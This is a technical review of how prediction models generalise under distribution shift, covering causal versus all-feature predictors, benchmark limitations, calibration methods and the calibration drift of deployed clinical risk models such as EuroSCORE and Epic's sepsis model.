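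### Better accuracy with worse probabilities

The study measures accuracy, and its results do not apply to calibration or coverage. A yes-or-no prediction depends only on whether the predicted risk is above or below 50%. At AUMC, 5.9% of the intensive care patients returned or died, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right 94.1% of the time. A model could double every patient's predicted risk without losing any accuracy, as long as no prediction crossed 50%.

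An invented example reproduces the pattern that Nastl and Hardt found and adds the probabilities. Suppose 5% of people in the source population and 10% in the target population have a condition. In both populations, a sign of the condition appears in 90% of those who have it and 2% of those who don't. The known causes give no information about who has the condition.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
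| Accuracy of always predicting "no" | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy of predicting from the sign | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| Risk the source model states when the sign is present | 70% | 70% |
| Actual frequency when the sign is present | 70% | 83% |
| Risk the source model states when the sign is absent | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Actual frequency when the sign is absent | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The model that uses an effect of the outcome is more accurate in both places, and its accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 5 for the constant prediction. But its probabilities are too low in the target, where people without the sign have twice the risk it predicts.

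Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple explanation for their result. If every domain is a positive reweighting of every other, then the best classifier in one is the best in all, so an analyst should approximate it using all the features. This is true when the weights depend only on the inputs, which is covariate shift with overlap. The probabilities then stay correct too. In the example above, the weights depend on the outcome, and the probabilities change even though the best decisions happen to stay the same.

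### Which assumptions failed

Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory" but show that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. Under the theorem they test, a predictor based on the causes has the lowest worst-case error under arbitrarily large interventions on the features. The theorem assumes that the data include every direct cause and that the mechanism producing the outcome stays the same.

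The choice of domains makes the second assumption doubtful in several tasks. In the hypertension task, the models train on people who are not overweight and make predictions for people who are. If body mass index is among the inputs, source and target do not overlap. If it is missing, P(Y|X) probably differs between them because obesity raises blood pressure. Causal features would offer no guarantee in either case.

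Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem concerns the worst target, but the experiment used one target per task. When the shift is mild, an unstable feature can still help more than it hurts. In simulations with known causes, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features did better only when the shift was strong and affected just the anti-causal features.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) reply to the study and attribute its result to hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome. When a confounder's distribution changes between domains, P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) can all change at once. A feature that does not cause the outcome can then improve predictions by providing information about the confounder.

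To see how, suppose a hidden variable U has a fixed value in each hospital and varies between hospitals with variance 9. In every hospital,

X = U + a, Y = X − 2U + e,

where a and e are independent normal noise with variance 1. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1. But hospitals with a high average X have a low average Y, so the best line through the pooled data has a slope of −0.8. Its errors have variance 4.6, and in a new hospital with U = 9, its 90% intervals cover 79% of outcomes. A record of U would make the prediction X − 2U available, which has an error variance of 1 and keeps its coverage everywhere. So would the hospital's own average of X, which equals U here and requires no outcomes.

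In a similar simulation, Reddy and colleagues find that regression on X alone learns a slope with the wrong sign, as do models trained with invariant risk minimisation. Adding summary statistics of X for each domain recovers the right sign, and adding a feature related to the confounder improves predictions further. They also prove that, under such shifts, predictions are most informative about the outcome only if the model learns relations specific to each domain. Using these relations in a new domain requires some knowledge of that domain. In the simulation, the average of X works only because its relation to U is the same in every domain.

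This reply explains why predictors that use all features can outperform causal ones, but using all features is still risky. If the new hospital recorded the proxy for U differently, the model would fail just as it does with an unstable symptom.

### Benchmarks that may not contain the danger

Another reply is that some benchmarks can't show whether a method avoids spurious features. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, which learns to recognise the background. If the test photographs come from a new camera but still show cows on grass, relying on the background doesn't reduce its accuracy.

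Salaudeen (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argues that many popular benchmarks lack harmful shifts in spurious features. On these benchmarks, standard training often achieves the highest accuracy in new domains. Models that do better on the source also usually do better on the target, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If spurious features did serious damage in the target, a model that exploited them would gain accuracy on the source and lose it on the target. Salaudeen therefore takes the pattern as a sign that harmful shifts are missing, and identifies benchmarks that the field should use instead.

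The earlier cause-and-symptom example shows how a set of targets can mislead in this way. If a benchmark had a hundred targets, all with the symptom's coefficient m between 0.5 and 2.5, the two-feature model would beat the cause-only model on every one. The benchmark would not show that at m = −1 the two-feature model's squared error is 3.5 times the cause-only model's.

An earlier paper, *Spawrious* (2023), describes this problem in WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts between real domains. It points out that the satellite images used for testing were taken several years after the training images, but do not reverse the spurious relations seen in training.

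Nastl and Hardt's results do not show whether harmful reversals are rare in practice or only rare in public datasets. Nastl and Hardt describe one case where a reversal was likely. In data from 78 US hospitals, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others, because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. A model trained on those records would label asthma patients low-risk. If doctors then used the model to decide whom to treat at home, the relation between asthma and death would probably reverse. Testing the model at another hospital with the same admission policy would not reveal this.

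A model that is more accurate on the source can have higher average accuracy on the target and still do worse on a large subset of target cases. Suppose a new model is more accurate than an old one on the source. On the target, the old model is 70% accurate on each of two groups, while the new model is 95% accurate on the first group, which contains 45% of cases, and 60% accurate on the second. The new model's overall accuracy is about 76%, so it looks like an improvement, although it is less accurate on the larger group. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for target subsets where models with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy. Some of the subsets they found contain more than half of the target cases.

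A search for this pattern will find some examples by chance, so the size of a subset is not enough to show a spurious relation. Salaudeen and colleagues describe the subsets as semantically coherent, meaning that their examples share a recognisable theme, which is more persuasive. A practitioner could look for the same theme in new data.

Methods that seek invariance may not do well even on a benchmark with a strong reversal. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious relations to clinical data and reversed them in the test domain. Invariance-seeking methods clearly beat standard training only when the relation was so strong that the standard model did worse than chance. Even then, they did much worse than a standard model trained without the spurious relation.

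### Training for calibration in every domain

Most of these comparisons rank models by accuracy. Wald and colleagues, whose theorems link calibration in many domains to the absence of unstable features, also turned calibration into a practical tool. They propose three ways to use it, from simplest to most complex:

- Among several trained models, choose one with a low average calibration error across the source domains.
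- Adjust a finished model's probabilities with a single increasing function that works well in every source domain.
- Add a penalty for miscalibration in each domain to the training objective.

The first method can detect errors that cancel in pooled data, as when a model predicts a 90% risk but the actual rate is 85% in one hospital and 95% in another. The second method can help such a model less, because it must change the 90% to the same number in both hospitals. Reducing the difference between the hospitals usually requires a model that relies on other features. The first method might find such a model, and the third tries to train one.

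Wald and colleagues tested the methods on four WILDS datasets and on a version of handwritten digits with misleading colours. They report significantly better performance on unseen domains, which is encouraging because the methods require no causal graph or target data. However, the results fall short of the theorems' guarantees, because a deep network trained on images from a few hospitals is unlikely to have as many domains as the theorems require.

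The result also doesn't show that the methods removed spurious features. Spurious relations need not reverse in a WILDS test domain, as the satellite images illustrate, and a model can improve there for other reasons, such as less overfitting. Nastl and Hardt's negative findings don't refute the claim either, because the five causal methods they tested did not include calibration across domains. A direct test would have to measure calibration within a new domain where a known spurious relation reverses.

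### When a few target labels are available

Researchers can use laboratory equipment to create strong shifts in real data. Kostin and colleagues tested their procedure for choosing between feature sets on a "light tunnel", a device with a coloured light source, polarising filters and sensors. Physicists understand the device well enough to draw its causal graph, and researchers can intervene on its parts separately.

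Kostin and colleagues predicted one sensor's reading from other measurements. They used three source domains with 10,000 cases each, and a target with a strong intervention that none of the sources contained. Without giving the procedure the causal graph, they tested which feature sets had a stable linear relation to the outcome across the three sources, and trained one candidate model on each set that passed. They then used a small labelled sample from the target to guide the choice among these models.

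Unlike in Nastl and Hardt's tasks, the model trained on all features did worst in the target domain. A model using only the features common to every stable set did better, but still not well. The procedure reached a low error with few target labels, and as labels accumulated it gained an advantage over choosing the candidate with the lowest error on those labels. Partial causal knowledge therefore helped here, under a shift much more severe and specific than a move between US regions.

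Kostin and colleagues' experiment with human cells shows how easily causal knowledge can be lacking. They tried to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, across domains that differed in which gene the experimenters had suppressed. No feature set passed the stability test, probably because many unobserved genes affect the observed ones. They then used all 512 possible subsets of the nine genes, so the procedure used target labels but no causal information.

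In a third experiment, the models estimated the brightness of the tunnel's light from camera images. The source domains varied too little for invariance to help. Standard training, invariant risk minimisation and a method that minimises error in the worst domain produced nearly the same model, which had a high error in the target domain. The new procedure combined 21 candidate models with the target labels and did well. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on those labels sometimes gave a worse model than training on the target labels alone.

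All three experiments measure the size of prediction errors, not the coverage of intervals.

### Estimating accuracy without target labels

If target labels are unavailable, an analyst might at least hope to learn how much accuracy the model has lost. Garg and colleagues, who proved that no method can do this for every shift, also developed one that often works. Average thresholded confidence has three steps:

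1. Record the model's confidence in each prediction on held-out source data.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's source accuracy.
3. Estimate the target accuracy as the share of unlabelled target cases above the same threshold.

Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate on the source. Its confidence is 95% on 60% of source cases, 75% on another 20%, and 55% on the rest. A threshold between 55% and 75% puts 80% of source cases above it, matching the accuracy. If confidence is 95% on 40% of target cases, 75% on 20%, and 55% on 40%, then 60% of target cases are above the threshold, so the estimated target accuracy is 60%. Averaging the confidences would give 75%. Networks tend to become overconfident under shift, so the lower estimate is often closer to the truth.

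In Garg and colleagues' experiments on image corruptions, rebuilt datasets and new subpopulations, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, which shows only that the method must fail on some shifts. Accuracy and confidence usually fell together on the benchmarks, but nothing in the unlabelled data guarantees that they will on the next shift.

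The method cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves the inputs unchanged. When the diagnostic threshold for diabetes fell, some labels changed but a model's inputs and confidence did not, so the method would still have estimated the source accuracy. For the earlier pair of targets with identical inputs, the accuracy of always predicting 1 differs by 16 percentage points, so any method that uses only the inputs is wrong by at least 8 points for one of them.

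Accuracy on the line is another way to estimate a new model's target accuracy. An analyst can plot the source and target accuracies of older models, fit a line, and use it to predict the new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. This requires target labels to measure the older models' accuracy, and the overall line would give misleading estimates on the subsets that Salaudeen and colleagues found.

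A correct estimate of accuracy can be used to correct a model's average confidence, but not necessarily its confidence in individual cases. In the example, lowering every confidence until the average is 60% would remove the overall overconfidence, but cases with 95% confidence might need a different correction from those with 55%. Target labels can be used to find such differences and to measure accuracy under any kind of shift. With 100 randomly chosen labelled cases, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

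## Calibration of deployed clinical models across time and hospitals

Clinical risk models are the best-documented case of calibration under real shifts, for three reasons. Hospitals record who died, who returned and who developed an infection, so they eventually obtain the outcome labels that many other users of prediction models lack. Errors in the probabilities matter because doctors compare predicted risks with treatment thresholds. Hospitals also adopt each other's models and keep them for years.

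### Drift over time

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Sharon Davis and colleagues built seven models to predict whether a patient will develop sudden kidney damage in hospital. They trained the models on 2003 admissions data from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested each one on admissions from the next nine years.

Van Calster and colleagues report that the area under the curve (AUC) of all seven models stayed at roughly 0.75, so they ranked patients about as well as before. AUC is the chance that a patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than one without it. Meanwhile, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the models overestimated the risk. The error grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

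Davis and colleagues linked the growing overestimation to the falling rate of kidney injury, and the differences between models to changes in how the predictors related to the outcome. The models could not have caused the drift by prompting treatment, because they were research models built years later from old records. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, also studied models that predict death within 30 days of admission to the same hospital system. Calibration again worsened while ranking held up, but here a changing mix of patients contributed to the drift.

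EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, its average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The model's AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 without a systematic decline.

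Drift can also begin within months. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. Each cell below gives the values at validation, in the first six months of use, and afterwards. A calibration slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme.

| What the system predicts | AUC | Calibration slope |
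|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 1.01 / 0.88 / 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.86 / 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 1.02 / 0.93 / 0.85 |
| A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.89 |

In the first two systems, calibration had clearly worsened while the AUC had barely changed. In the system based on scans, ranking and calibration declined together. Outcome rates hardly changed, and shifts in patient demographics were only weakly associated with the decline. Calibration was worse when more inputs were missing or data arrived late. If laboratory results start to arrive after the model has made its prediction, the recorded inputs carry different information about the outcome, so P(Y|X) can change even though the patients have not. However, these are associations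 in four anonymous systems, and Kopanitsa does not treat them as proof of cause.

### The same model in other hospitals

Differences between hospitals can be just as large. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Overall, deaths were 0.65 times the predicted number, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital adopting the model therefore could not know in advance whether the model would overestimate deaths fourfold or underestimate them by almost half.

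Models also often rank patients less accurately in new data. Across 104 models of cardiovascular disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of this drop arose because the new patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank even if P(Y|X) is unchanged.

The best-known failure of a deployed clinical model is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health record software company Epic Systems released in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model ranked patients poorly, with an AUC of 0.63, and was poorly calibrated. At the study's alert threshold, it flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

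Epic, the developer, had reported much better results, but dataset shift is only one possible reason. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic had defined sepsis differently, using billing codes alone, and that its analysis was not wrong. Like the new diabetes threshold, this different definition changes P(Y|X).

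Another problem was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. When researchers used only data from before any tests or treatment, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Predictors that depend on doctors' decisions, such as antibiotics and the test orders in the earlier sepsis graph, also transfer badly between hospitals.

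Image models can rely on hospital routines in the same way. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and other characteristics, and to 0.52 when they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems that had all made this adjustment.

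| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate among the patients analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version of the sepsis model ranked patients better than the old one at every site, but its scores were still not comparable across sites. Michigan and Emory had similar sepsis rates, yet catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

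### When predictions change treatment

A model in use can also cause a shift. Suppose it correctly predicts a 40% risk of deterioration under usual care for a group of patients, and doctors give extra treatment to everyone with a predicted risk above 30%. If the treatment halves the risk, only 20% of the group deteriorate, and the model appears to overestimate their risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrated the prediction to 20%, these patients would no longer get the extra treatment, and 40% would deteriorate again.

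The original 40% was correct as the risk without extra treatment. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, nobody can observe the outcome without that treatment once a patient has received it. A hospital therefore has to decide which risk the model should predict, and it needs records of who received the treatment to estimate that risk.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counts as a case only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so an alert that prompts both can turn a flagged patient into a recorded case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider a large effect less likely, because sepsis rates stayed near their earlier levels and all four systems had already used alerts from the first version.

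### Recalibration on local outcomes

The usual remedy for poor calibration is to keep the model and adjust its probabilities using local outcomes:

log-odds of the new risk = a + b × log-odds of the old risk.

Intercept updating fixes the slope b at 1 and estimates only the intercept a. This multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same factor, which is the right correction for a pure label shift. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* uses it for a model of coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, after finding aneurysm rates of 2.4% in one hospital's patients and 9.7% in another's.

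Slope updating also estimates b, which corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. A thyroid cancer model in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* had an AUC of nearly 0.90 at a second hospital but a calibration slope of only 0.304. With b = 0.304 and a = 0, updating changes a prediction of 90% to 66% and one of 10% to 34%.

Neither update changes the ranking of patients if b is positive, so neither can repair a model that ranks badly. They also can't fix errors that differ between groups with the same prediction. For example, MSZ's intensive care model slightly overestimated the average risk for AUMC's patients but underestimated it for those without heart surgery. Intercept updating would lower every prediction, so the average for patients without heart surgery would fall from 7.6% to about 6.6%, further from the observed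 9.2%.

In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured how many labels recalibration needs. They used a 2015 survey of US high school students to build a score that identifies those who reported a suicide attempt in the past year, then applied it to four later surveys. The score is not a deployed clinical model, but the surveys were large enough for them to repeat each update 50 times.

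Calibration counted as close if the intercept was within 0.1 of zero and the slope was between 0.9 and 1.1. With 1,000 new labels, including about 80 to 115 attempts, updating the intercept achieved this in 76% to 88% of repetitions, depending on the survey. With 2,000 labels, it did so in 92% to 100%. Updating the slope as well was less reliable at 1,000 labels, because the slopes were already close to 1 and estimating a second parameter only added noise. Refitting the whole model on 250 labels reduced its AUC by about 0.04.

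These figures are specific to one score, but a simple calculation gives a lower limit on the uncertainty. In a random sample, the standard error of a is at least about 1/√n, where n is the number of cases with the outcome. With 100 such cases, the corrected odds are therefore uncertain by at least about 10%. Halving this minimum takes 400 cases.

How long a correction helps depends on how calibration changes afterwards. In 2017 the score overestimated risk, with a calibration intercept of −0.27. In 2021 the unchanged score was almost perfectly calibrated, with an intercept of 0.03. If a health agency had corrected the score in 2017 and kept the correction, the corrected score would have been slightly worse than the original by 2019, and in 2021 the true odds would have been about a third higher than it predicted.

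Other models stay calibrated for longer. Ma and colleagues cite a study of about 13 million later medical visits in which suicide risk models remained stable and annual redevelopment brought no consistent benefit. Davis and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to update models when drift is rapid instead of on a fixed schedule of once or twice a year. This requires continued monitoring, but outcomes can take time to arrive. In Kopanitsa's study, sepsis labels took 3 to 14 days and confirmed diagnoses took 2 to 8 weeks.

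### Causal selection of predictors in practice

Choosing predictors on causal grounds might reduce the need for such repairs, but hospitals have hardly tried it. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) searched for methods of building clinical models that keep their performance in new populations. They included 18 articles, 13 from the 1,761 they found by September 2023 and five from other sources. Fewer than half of the 18 use causal knowledge.

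Even these articles define causal selection differently. One approach keeps only the causes of the outcome. Ploddi and colleagues note that this doesn't help with diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms used as inputs. Another approach keeps the "Markov blanket", the set of variables that makes all others irrelevant for predicting the outcome, which includes the outcome's effects. In the earlier cause-and-symptom example, this approach would keep both features, and the prediction intervals would fail when the symptom's mechanism changed.

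The review concludes that these methods depend on strong assumptions about the causal graph, that developers rarely use them, and that researchers still need to compare them on real data. It therefore provides no evidence that causal selection keeps deployed models calibrated. Pooling varied data is not a reliable alternative, since in one included study, combining models from several healthcare databases improved the ranking of patients in an unseen database but calibration remained poor there.

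### Finding out which assumption failed

A hospital with enough outcome data can establish that its model is miscalibrated and by how much. Finding the cause is harder. A change in the outcome rate does not identify the cause, because the rate can change with the inputs, P(Y|X), or both.

A fixed model's average prediction changes only if its inputs change. EuroSCORE's average prediction rose by 2 percentage points, so the recorded inputs indicated higher risk than before, yet the death rate fell by 1.3 points. The most likely explanation is that patients with the same recorded inputs had become less likely to die. The averages aren't enough to tell why. Surgery and anaesthesia may have improved, but hospitals may also have recorded patients' other illnesses more thoroughly, which would raise the predicted risk even if patients were no sicker.

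Ma and colleagues had individual records with outcomes from every survey, so they could divide each change in the rate of reported attempts since 2015 into two main parts:

| Survey | Total change | Through the inputs | Through the relation between inputs and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | −1.2 points | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| 2019 | +0.3 points | +1.1 | −0.8 |
| 2021 | +1.6 points | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| 2023 | +0.9 points | +1.9 | −1.0 |

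The original score was best calibrated in 2021, even though the rate had changed most by then, because nearly all of that change came through inputs that the score uses. It was worst calibrated in 2017, despite a smaller change in the rate, because the relation between the inputs and the outcome had changed.

Even with this analysis, the survey data can't show why the relation changed. Between 2021 and 2023 the survey moved from autumn to spring and from paper to tablets, and its response rate fell from 57.5% to 35.4%. Any of these changes could have altered the relation, as could a real change in students' lives.
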